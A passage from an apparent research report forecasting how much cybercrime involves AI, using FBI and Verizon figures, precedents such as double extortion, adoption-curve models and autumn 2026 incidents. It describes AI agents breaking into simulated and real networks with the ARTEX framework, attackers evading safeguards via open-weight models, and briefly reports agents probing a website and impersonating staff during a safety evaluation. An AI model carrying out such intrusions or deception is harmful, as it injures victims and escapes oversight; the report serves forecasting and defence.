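In the first row, the average loss is about twice as high for AI-related complaints, mostly because they are so often about investment fraud, where losses are higher with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss is 24% higher when AI is involved. In romance and technical support fraud, it is lower. The average for business email fraud comes from so few complaints that a handful of large thefts could explain it.

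Even the 24% difference may not be due to AI. People who lost large sums probably write longer complaints, which gives them more chances to mention AI. If AI caused the whole difference, it added about $120 million to the losses in these 4,356 cases, a fifth of the $632 million in losses that the FBI labelled as involving AI. The real addition could be much larger, because AI may have helped fraudsters reach victims they otherwise wouldn't have, and because so many cases carry no label.

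Total losses should reflect those extra victims. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. They then rose by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest of the five, at more than $4 billion each. If AI had set off an explosion in fraud, we would expect faster percentage growth after 2022. But growth might have slowed even more without AI, and the earlier years included a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom.

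Records of intrusions up to late 2025 point the same way. In Verizon's data, 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the year before, although AI was presumably writing more of the emails. Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of breaches, but the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69% of victims paid nothing. Google Cloud counted a record number of sites in 2025 where ransomware groups published victims' data, but thought the groups' profit margins had probably shrunk, partly because of police action and better security. If AI had made it easier to start a ransomware group, one would expect roughly this combination of more groups and thinner margins, but one would also expect it after the police broke up several large gangs.

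Verizon's work with Anthropic suggests that defenders coped because most of the malware people developed with AI used well-known techniques. A median of 55 existing programs already did the same thing, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. Security products already have some chance of catching new malware of a familiar kind.

So up to the end of 2025, AI's share of attacks was probably growing much faster than the harm it added. That may no longer be true, because none of these totals covers 2026, when the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used agents to rob dozens of organisations and the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September. An agent that breaks into companies its operator would never have had time to attack adds harm that would not otherwise have happened, unlike AI that only corrects an attacker's spelling.

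### The best current estimates

The table gives the most defensible figure for each type of crime. Where that figure is based only on what victims noticed, the true share is probably several times higher.

| Type of crime | Best estimate of the share involving AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | At least 51% of messages in April 2025, probably well above that now | Counts messages, so a few heavy senders could produce most of it |
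| Business email fraud | At least 14% of emails in April 2025, perhaps a quarter now | Sensitive to false positives, and the newer figure is an extrapolation |
| Investment fraud | 6% of complaints and 7% of losses in 2025 mention AI | Victims often can't tell, and some fraudsters only pretend to offer AI products |
| Romance fraud | 2.7% of complaints and 2.0% of losses in 2025 mention AI | Victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages |
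| Ransomware | No usable estimate | The 80% figure classified groups instead of attacks, and victims almost never see how attackers prepared |
| Breaches of organisations in general | No measured share | The often-quoted 31% is the share that began with a software flaw |
| All online crime reported to the FBI | 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses in 2025 mention AI | One year of data, and a mention of AI is not evidence of its use |

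## How quickly earlier attack techniques spread

For most kinds of cybercrime, forecasters have at most one or two measurements of the share that involves AI, too few to show how fast it is growing. They can instead use base rates from earlier techniques. In the fastest well-measured case, a new form of extortion went from rare to half of ransomware cases in about a year. Other techniques took many years, and most methods that researchers demonstrate never become common. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends heavily on which of these earlier techniques AI resembles.

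### Seven techniques that caught on

Most of the measured shares come from Coveware and Mandiant. Coveware helps companies that have received a ransom demand and publishes quarterly figures on its cases. Mandiant publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents Mandiant's figures for 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* compares them with earlier years. The dates of first criminal use in the table are approximate.

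| Technique | First criminal use | Common by | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double extortion | 2019 | 2020 | Almost 50% of Coveware's ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2020, 84% in late 2021 |
| Ransomware as a service | Mid-2010s or earlier | 2020 at the latest | At least half of Coveware's cases in late 2020 |
| Cobalt Strike | 2016 or earlier | 2020 | Over 25% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021, 2% in 2025 |
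| Handing a break-in over to another group | Before 2022 | Not yet | 4% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022, 9% in 2025 |
| Voice phishing of company staff | 1990s or earlier | 2025 | 11% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 |
| Business email fraud | About 2013 | Mid-2010s | 2.5% of complaints to the FBI in 2025, but about 15% of losses |
| Covert cryptocurrency mining | Early 2010s | 2018 | No comparable figure |

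In ransomware as a service, developers write the malware and let other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks for a cut of the ransom. In Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands*, the shares of the six groups that Coveware has described as working with affiliates (Sodinokibi, Egregor, Conti, Netwalker, Maze and Phobos) add up to 50% of its cases in the last quarter of 2020. Coveware gives no total for this model, and the true share was probably higher because the list of groups leaves out the small ones.

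Cobalt Strike may be the closest precedent for agentic offensive frameworks. It is commercial software for authorised security testing, on sale since 2012, which criminals copied and used to control machines they had broken into. It was the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, up to 2024. If agentic frameworks took as long to go from release to the top of such a list, they would get there in the 2030s. Cobalt Strike also shows that use of a technique can collapse after its peak, which a logistic curve can't represent because it only rises.

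Email phishing has declined too. It was the entry point for 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022, according to SecurityWeek, and for 6% in 2025. Kutscher credits better automatic filtering and thinks attackers switched to phoning staff. Verizon, which collects breaches from many more sources, found no decline between its last two reports, so the decline may be partly specific to Mandiant's clients. Yet between 2022 and 2025, chatbots made phishing emails nearly free to write. A 2022 forecast that AI would raise email phishing's share of intrusions would have been wrong on Mandiant's figures, even though the share of phishing emails written with AI rose steeply.

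The choice of denominator affects how fast a technique appears to spread, as well as how common it appears. The share of all Mandiant investigations in which one group broke in and handed access to another roughly doubled in three years. Among ransomware intrusions alone, the share that began with someone else's earlier break-in doubled in one year, from 15% to 30%.

### Why double extortion took only a year

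Until 2019, a ransomware gang usually only locked a company's files, and a company with good backups could ignore the ransom demand. In double extortion, the gang copies the data first and also threatens to publish it. Coveware's *The Marriage of Data Exfiltration and Ransomware* (2020) estimates that before the last quarter of 2019, less than 5% of extortion cases at companies involved stolen data, and that gangs almost never combined locking files with a threat to publish them. Then the Maze group released one victim's files as an example and set up a public site to name others. Another group, DoppelPaymer, had a version of its payment page that let it turn the threat on or off for each victim, perhaps to test whether the threat made people more likely to pay.

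The share of ransomware attacks that came with a threat to leak data rose from 30% in the second quarter of 2020 (KnowBe4's *Cyberattacks Involving Both Data Exfiltration and Ransomware* (2020), quoting Coveware's figures) to almost 50% in the third (Coveware's *Ransomware Demands continue to rise as Data Exfiltration becomes common*) and 70% in the fourth. It reached 77% in early 2021 (Coveware's *Ransomware attack vectors shift as new software vulnerability exploits abound* (2021)). By the end of that year, Coveware found data theft in 84% of attacks.

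These figures cover companies that sought Coveware's help. The antivirus company Emsisoft estimated that the share for all ransomware attacks in 2020 was "at least a tenth", according to Computer Weekly's *‘Name-and-shame’ ransomware attacks increasing in prevalence*. Small victims with little worth publishing probably account for much of the difference. A forecaster who mixed the two series could find a false trend.

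Three features of double extortion help explain why it spread so quickly. The gangs already had access to the data, so they needed no new skill and hardly any new software. The leak sites were public, so every rival could see that the method worked, and such visibility is unusual in cybercrime. A few developers also decided for many attackers whether to adopt it. Sodinokibi and Maze together accounted for 30% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2020, and each had dozens of affiliates.

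AI agents for intrusion have only some of these advantages. They require new software and someone who can tell when the model is wrong, and their successes are mostly invisible. But if two or three large ransomware services included an agent in the package they give affiliates, use could rise sharply within months, regardless of what ordinary forum users thought of it. This possibility is easy to overlook if one assumes that each criminal decides independently.

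Coveware itself misjudged the technique. In January 2020 it predicted that the threat of exposure would fail in the long term, because well-advised companies have to disclose a breach anyway and because shame makes people stubborn. It was partly right about victims, since the share of threatened companies that paid fell from 74.8% to 59.6% between the third and fourth quarters of 2020. But gangs kept adopting the method as it became less effective, because copying the data took little extra work and some victims still paid. The same could easily happen with AI-enabled techniques. A technique only has to bring in enough money to justify the effort, so frequent failure is weak evidence that criminals will drop it.

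### Methods that stayed in the laboratory

A forecast based only on techniques that caught on will overestimate the chance that the next one will. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in the design of most modern processors. Both got a lot of attention and led to years of work on defences, but neither has caused a well-documented wave of crime, because criminals had easier ways to get what they wanted.

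Nobody keeps a list of every attack technique that failed, but software vulnerabilities are a useful substitute because each one gets an entry in a public catalogue whether or not anyone ever attacks it. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found that 23% of published vulnerabilities had exploit code, which shows how to attack them, but only 2% had been seen in real attacks (*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*). Vulnerabilities with exploit code were seven times as likely to be attacked as those without it. These figures imply that attackers used about 6% of the vulnerabilities with exploit code and fewer than 1% of the rest.

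Later studies give a similar picture.

- By May 2024, attackers had exploited 13,807 of the 237,687 vulnerabilities ever published, or about 6%, according to IT Security Guru (2024). Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, which covers the same study, adds that fewer than 5% of the exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten.
- Of some 18,000 vulnerabilities from 2019, attackers exploited 473 in a way likely to affect businesses, and only 6% of those reached more than one organisation in a hundred (TechRadar's *Only a tiny percentage of security vulnerabilities are actually exploited*).
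- In the first half of 2026, 19% of 21,667 newly disclosed flaws had exploit code, and attackers were exploiting 239 flaws, some of them probably older (Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*).

Out of every 1,000 published flaws, attackers eventually use about 60, and fewer than three become a problem for a large part of the world's organisations.

That figure is too low to use as a base rate for AI in general. A software flaw usually matters only to people who attack one product, whereas almost any criminal can use a chatbot, and many already do. The figure is better suited to narrow inventions, such as malware that consults a model while it runs. If these inventions follow the record of exploit code, most demonstrations of them will never matter to criminals, and the few that do will mostly stay rare.

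### The latest figures on exploitation

If AI were speeding up attacks generally, the effect would probably show first in how many flaws attackers exploit and how soon they exploit them. Both have changed in 2026, though less than one would think from the headlines.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 additions in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Newly published vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities fell to 1.4%. It had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. The 1.4% isn't comparable with the 6% above, which covers everything attackers have exploited over many years.

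People are finding many more flaws, partly with AI, and attackers can't or needn't use most of them, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that attackers are slowing down. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be half that or nearly double it.

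Google's count looks more alarming. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, a 67% rise in the monthly rate of exploitation. After an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

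Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while Flashpoint counted 239 and VulnCheck 495 in six. The companies evidently have very different standards for what to include, so a trend is meaningful only within one company's series.

The same goes for speed, where the published figures seem to contradict one another.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
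| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share exploited on or before the day of publication | 23.6% (2024), 29% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

Mandiant's average is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a patch. A few such cases can dominate an average. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it, the average would be about −7 days, even though makers patched nine of the ten flaws before attackers exploited them. VulnCheck's median is much less sensitive to extreme cases, but its list includes many old flaws that attackers began exploiting late. The shares in the last row, which come from Garrity and from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), rose and then fell back.

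The drop in the median from 120 to 80 days is probably the best evidence of acceleration, but part of it may reflect a jump in the number of new flaws. Such a jump means a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent, so the typical exploited flaw will be younger even if attackers treat each one as before. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days of publication, in line with Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

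The newest numbers come from the security company Rapid7 and cover the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports one of them in the title *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers took three days or less, on average, to exploit serious flaws. It also reports that AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, which is surely an undercount but is one of the few published figures for AI use in intrusions.

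### IBM's threshold for attacks on AI

Most people who use history to forecast cybercrime say only that criminals always adopt new technology eventually. In February 2024, IBM's threat intelligence team, X-Force, tried to derive an explicit trigger from history. The *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024* predicted widespread attacks on AI systems once a single AI technology approached 50% of the market, or once the market had narrowed to three technologies or fewer.

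This forecast concerns attacks on AI, such as stealing from a company's model or hijacking its AI agents. It does not concern criminals who use AI, though readers can easily confuse the two. The reasoning is economic. Developing tools to attack a product takes time and money, which pays off only if many potential victims use the same product. IBM (2024) offers three precedents:

- Windows Server came to dominate company networks, and criminals developed ransomware attacks that relied on its system for managing users.
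- Microsoft 365 approached half of its market, and business email fraud took off.
- A few providers came to dominate rented cloud computing, and criminals began secretly mining cryptocurrency on their customers' machines.

The idea is plausible, but three successes are weak evidence for a threshold as exact as 50%. IBM doesn't list any technologies that passed the threshold without a wave of attacks, or any below it that criminals attacked widely. The second precedent is also doubtful, because a fraudster can pose as a supplier and ask for payment regardless of which email provider people use. Breaking into a real account does help, though, and is easier to repeat when everyone uses the same provider.

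Whether the market has reached the threshold depends on how it is defined. ChatGPT already had well over half of consumer chatbot web traffic when IBM made the forecast, so IBM presumably meant use inside companies. Businesses still choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers, so the condition of three or fewer has not been met. The largest supplier's share is probably below half, though there is no agreed figure. A year after the forecast, IBM said in *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2025 highlights attackers steal, and sell, user identities* (2025) that large-scale attacks on AI "haven't materialized yet". According to TechFinitive's *Cybercriminals using GenAI to make their lives easier*, IBM thought the variety of AI products was still protecting them.

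Smaller attacks have started before the threshold has been reached. Garrity found that 28 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in early 2026 were in AI products. Attackers who got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, stole passwords and keys, installed mining software and tried to move to other machines. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) counted 300,000 stolen AI chatbot logins for sale. IBM predicted when attacks would become widespread, so this evidence doesn't refute its prediction, but it suggests that attackers can profit from AI systems with methods they already have. The threshold can't be used to predict criminals' own use of AI, because a criminal needs only one good model, however many competitors that model has.

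### Two data points and three ceilings

Suppose that AI agents run 5% of intrusions this year and 10% next year. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend with a logistic curve can write the formula as

F / (K − F) = e^(r(t − m))

where F is the share at time t, K the ceiling, r the speed and m the midpoint, as before. The left side compares those who have adopted the technique with those who still will. It grows by the same factor, e^r, every year.

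With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio goes from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11. Multiplying by 2.11 for each of the next three years gives a ratio of about 1.05, or a share of 51%. With a ceiling of 20%, the ratio goes from 5/15 to 10/10, a factor of 3. Three years later it is 27, and the share is 27/28 of the ceiling, or 19%.

| Year | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
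| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 19% | 37% | 51% |

All three curves fit the first two years perfectly, so no statistical method can distinguish them. Even a third year would help only if the measurement were accurate to within a percentage point or two. The speed is also uncertain, because errors of one percentage point are normal, as the email detectors showed. If the true share in year 1 were 9% instead of 10%, the forecast for year 4 with a ceiling of 100% would fall from 51% to 40%. If it were 11%, the forecast would rise to 62%.

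At the end of 2020, a forecaster would have had three quarterly figures for double extortion, of about 30%, 49% and 70%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits them almost exactly and predicts 99% for the last quarter of 2021. The actual figure was 84%, and a ceiling of around 85% fits the whole series much better. The forecaster would have set the ceiling too high despite having data from past the curve's midpoint, which is far more than anyone has for AI-run intrusions.

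A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling on a technique's adoption from something other than the adoption curve. The criminologists' six-stage model helps a little, because it lists bottlenecks that might limit a technique's spread. It also helps a little to consider which attackers would never need the technique. For example, an attacker who buys a working password for $50 may not care whether an AI agent could have found it.

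### One more tool, or an input to everything?

People who see AI as one more tool would take their base rates from cases like Cobalt Strike. Hughes and colleagues point out that software innovations often take a long time to adapt to local conditions, even in legitimate industry, where investors and institutions protect promising ideas until they work. Criminals lack that protection. When something succeeds, others tend to copy it rather than explore further, so early uses of AI could persist while better ones go untried. The investigators' overall judgements fit this view, at least until recently. Mandiant, for example, does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and still attributes most breaches to human error and poorly run systems.

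The opposing argument is that AI is a general tool, like the internet, rather than a technique. The internet became part of nearly every kind of fraud and made each kind cheaper, so nobody now asks what share of fraud uses it. AI could likewise speed up every earlier technique in the table, by writing ransom notes, voicing phone calls and finding machines to mine cryptocurrency on. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw before the public patch was available, starting from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI in a related way, to work out what a patch repairs and then attack those who haven't installed it. If the opposing argument is right, the old speeds are too slow for forecasting AI-enabled techniques, because criminals adopted the earlier ones without AI's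 help.

The second view explains more of what happened in 2026, but its supporters tend to infer too much from it. Mandiant's average time to exploitation had already fallen by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, mostly before models could do much to help. The median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools straight away. Double extortion, the fastest case, spread without AI's help. Cybercrime was speeding up anyway, so a forecaster who attributes all the recent acceleration to AI will predict too much further acceleration.

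The internet also transformed crime slowly. According to Hughes and colleagues, hackers were meeting on electronic bulletin boards in the 1980s, and larger communities formed in the 1990s. Cybercrime became an industry, with specialists selling each step as a service, only from the 2000s. A technology with many criminal uses may eventually be widely adopted, but not necessarily quickly. AI may still spread faster than the internet did, because criminals already have computers, markets and customers, and need only a subscription.

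The internet is the better comparison for forecasting the share of attacks in which AI helped with at least one step, and the ceiling for that share is probably close to 100%. Cobalt Strike seems a closer comparison for the share in which an AI agent runs the intrusion, because criminals have other ways of doing the same job, defenders can learn to recognise agents, and some criminals will never need them.

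### How wide the range is

The speeds in three of the measured cases can be compared directly. The table applies each speed to Rapid7's 8%, on the generous assumptions that this figure is accurate and that the ceiling is 100%.

| Precedent | Time from 5% to 50% at that speed | AI's share in late 2027 | AI's share in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers between groups, all intrusions, 2022–2025 | About 10 years | 10% | 13% |
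| Ransomware that began with someone else's break-in, 2024–2025 | About 3 years | 17% | 34% |
| Double extortion, 2019–2020 | About 1 year | 61% | 97% |

So the base rates give a range of 10% to 61% after one year. A ceiling of 20% would keep the share below that level at any of these speeds. All three precedents were growing during the years measured, so the table leaves out techniques that stalled and declines like Cobalt Strike's.

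A range this wide should constrain a forecast only loosely, and it is most useful for testing extreme claims. If agents went from a small minority of intrusions to most of them within a year, they would match the fastest case on record. That case required almost no new tools or skills, so anyone predicting a repeat should be able to say why agents will spread as easily. Someone who expects hardly any change by 2028 has to explain why AI would spread as slowly as handovers between groups, when criminals can try it for the price of a subscription. The middle row is a reasonable first guess, but even a year or two of good data on AI itself, including how long criminals have taken to use each new capability, should count for more than any of these precedents.

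## The delay between what models can do and what criminals do with them

If criminals took up each new AI capability after a fairly regular delay, forecasters could predict criminal use by testing the latest models. This delay includes the time from a public demonstration to the first confirmed criminal use, and the time from then to routine use. In April 2026, a model performed strikingly well on a test about five months before a sharp rise in AI-enabled attacks. But the attackers mostly used cheap models rather than that one, so it is unclear how useful the test was as a warning.

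### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, has stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

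*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's head wrote that his team had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

A criminal could not simply repeat this result with the models' public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

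Criminals can avoid commercial safeguards by using open-weight models, so it matters how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

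If the gap stays the same, open-weight models should match Claude Mythos Preview around the end of 2026 and the two OpenAI models by about the middle of 2027. Both dates are rough because Epoch AI's estimate of the gap comes from an index of test scores, and a model with the right score might still fail on a simulated network. The starting dates are also uncertain. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, but GPT-6 Astra already shared first place on Epoch AI's general index on 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Counting from October moves the date for matching the OpenAI models to spring 2027.

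### The tool behind many of the autumn attacks

Much of the evidence from autumn 2026 concerns one agentic offensive framework, ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer published it for free on GitHub in July or August (accounts differ). A user describes a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX works with almost any model. The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it in October, but copies and a paid version remained available, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

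The best-confirmed case is the attack on the European Commission, whose staff noticed the first signs on 22 October. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools" (The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026)). The EU had never before reported an attack that used an AI tool (Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026)). The link to ARTEX is less certain because it comes from an unnamed EU official who spoke to Politico.

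Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. But the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and did not say who was responsible. The attackers may have been spies, in which case the best-confirmed AI-enabled attack of the autumn was not cybercrime in the usual sense.

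### The British and American warnings

The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic frameworks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later work.

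The agency helps victims and named six frameworks, so it presumably based its claim of a "marked rise" on traces of particular tools. But it gave no numbers, and the rise could be from five cases to 20 or from 100 to 200. Part of the rise could also come from better detection, because once investigators know what a framework's traffic looks like, they can recognise attacks that they would have mistaken for ordinary scanning in the spring.

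Better detection can't be the whole explanation, though, because nobody could have used ARTEX before its release. Attackers may have switched to it from other tools, which would raise the number of AI-enabled attacks without raising the total.

In its first warning, on 13 November, the FBI dated malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In one example, a series of attacks for money on South Korean financial institutions, the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the alert. Another example was a breach at the software company ConnectWise, which Microsoft attributes to Chinese state-backed attackers.

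The FBI issued the second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It also covers other frameworks, and describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide.

Investigators link such attacks to AI through traces of the tool and through behaviour, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that failed, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Sensible adaptation to each failure is stronger evidence of a model than speed, because ordinary programs can also work fast. Even when a model is involved, the person in charge may not be a criminal. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October, AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during another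 company's safety evaluation.

The FBI gave no count of incidents either. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels publicly visible on the internet between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the engineer removed the tool. Removal did not stop the spread, and the publicity may have attracted new users. But security researchers also run ARTEX, and the presence of a control panel doesn't show that an attack took place. ThreatRoundup also reports that Switzerland's cyber security agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, which is one of the few official counts.

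The first FBI warning coincided with an outage at Microsoft 365, a halt to flights across the United States and problems at large banks. No evidence has linked these events to ARTEX, as Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?*, but some people blamed AI for them.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

The most dramatic figure of the autumn, the number of breaches reported in Japan, has the weakest link to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 breach reports a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the September total as 303. The daily rate rose from under seven in spring to ten in September and 52 in October.

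*Double Trouble* links these breaches to AI only by saying that many "are thought" to involve it. Greig reports ARTEX attacks on financial institutions in Japan, but the commission's count excludes financial firms.

Shared suppliers may account for much of the jump. When an attacker breaks into a company that sends emails or analyses customers for other businesses, each of those businesses may have to file a report. On 13 November an attack on one such supplier, Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). That is more than the 2,094 reports the commission received from April to mid-October. If three smaller attacks in early October had each produced 150 reports, they would account for more than half of the 830.

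Jiji Press also cites a private survey that counted fewer than ten breaches a month at such suppliers until the summer and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches overall. So attacks on suppliers did increase, though by much less than the number of reports might suggest. The survey's researchers think attackers are targeting these suppliers as AI develops, but the count does not show whether the attackers used AI.

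Two other explanations are plausible but don't fit the timing. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that AI has removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. But chatbots could write good Japanese well before 2026, so this would better explain a gradual rise than a fivefold jump in a month. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* reports that the ransomware group Qilin has called Japan's computer security among the weakest in the world. Weak security is a good reason to attack Japan with or without AI, but Japan's security was presumably just as weak in the spring.

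Late October also brought many announcements of serious flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The announcements probably came too late to affect Japan's figures much, but attackers without AI could have exploited the flaws elsewhere.

### Do other records show the rise?

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of 289 reported attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It also records whether AI carried out part of the attack itself or only assisted a person.

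| Year | Attacks on the list | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The compilers warn that they count published reports, so the list reflects what people noticed and wrote up. Agent-run attacks are also more newsworthy than chatbot-written emails, which inflates the last column. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks. Still, publicity alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in agent-run cases within a year.

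Polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). The polls ended before the October attacks and covered individuals, whereas the frameworks mostly threaten organisations. The polls are therefore better evidence against a summer surge in AI-enabled fraud than against the autumn rise.

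AI-enabled intrusions almost certainly increased in the autumn, but nobody has shown by how much, or how many of them would have happened without AI.

### Two British statements, three weeks apart

On 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review, Martin said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. On 24 November the agency announced the marked rise since September. The two statements appear to conflict, since both cover September and October.

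However, they are about different quantities. If attackers carried out 1,000 attacks in both August and October, and the number using AI rose from 50 to 200, AI-enabled attacks would have quadrupled without any rise in overall exploitation.

The first statement is also about a *matching* rise, which is a demanding standard. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Google's count of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds, which is a large increase but does not match the rise in disclosures. Many of the autumn attackers also did not need a newly discovered vulnerability. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which an agent can find in minutes.

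So the statements don't contradict each other. But someone who heard only the first would have thought that attackers weren't yet making much use of AI, although the agency now dates the marked rise to two months earlier. Either its analysts recognised the pattern only in November, or they already knew of it but didn't think it belonged in a statement about vulnerabilities. Either way, the lack of visible exploitation was poor evidence that attackers were waiting.

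### How long is the delay?

The table estimates the delay for three capabilities.

| Capability | Public demonstration | First confirmed criminal use | First delay | Second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fraudulent messages | ChatGPT, November 2022 | The dating-fraud tool Love GPT, 2023 | 1–13 months | Under 3 years |
| Agents that exploit software flaws | University of Illinois tests, April 2024 | Extortion with Claude Code, summer 2025 | 14–16 months | More than 15 months, if routine use has not begun |
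| Attacks with ARTEX | Its release, July or August 2026 | South Korean financial institutions, by mid-November 2026 | Under 5 months | Unknown |

These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on which demonstration the delay is measured from. The Illinois agents exploited single flaws. If the first real demonstration of an agent-run intrusion was the complete attack on a simulated network in April 2026, the extortionist acted eight to ten months before it. The first delay for much the same crime is therefore about 15 months if measured from the Illinois demonstration, or about minus nine months if measured from the one in April 2026.

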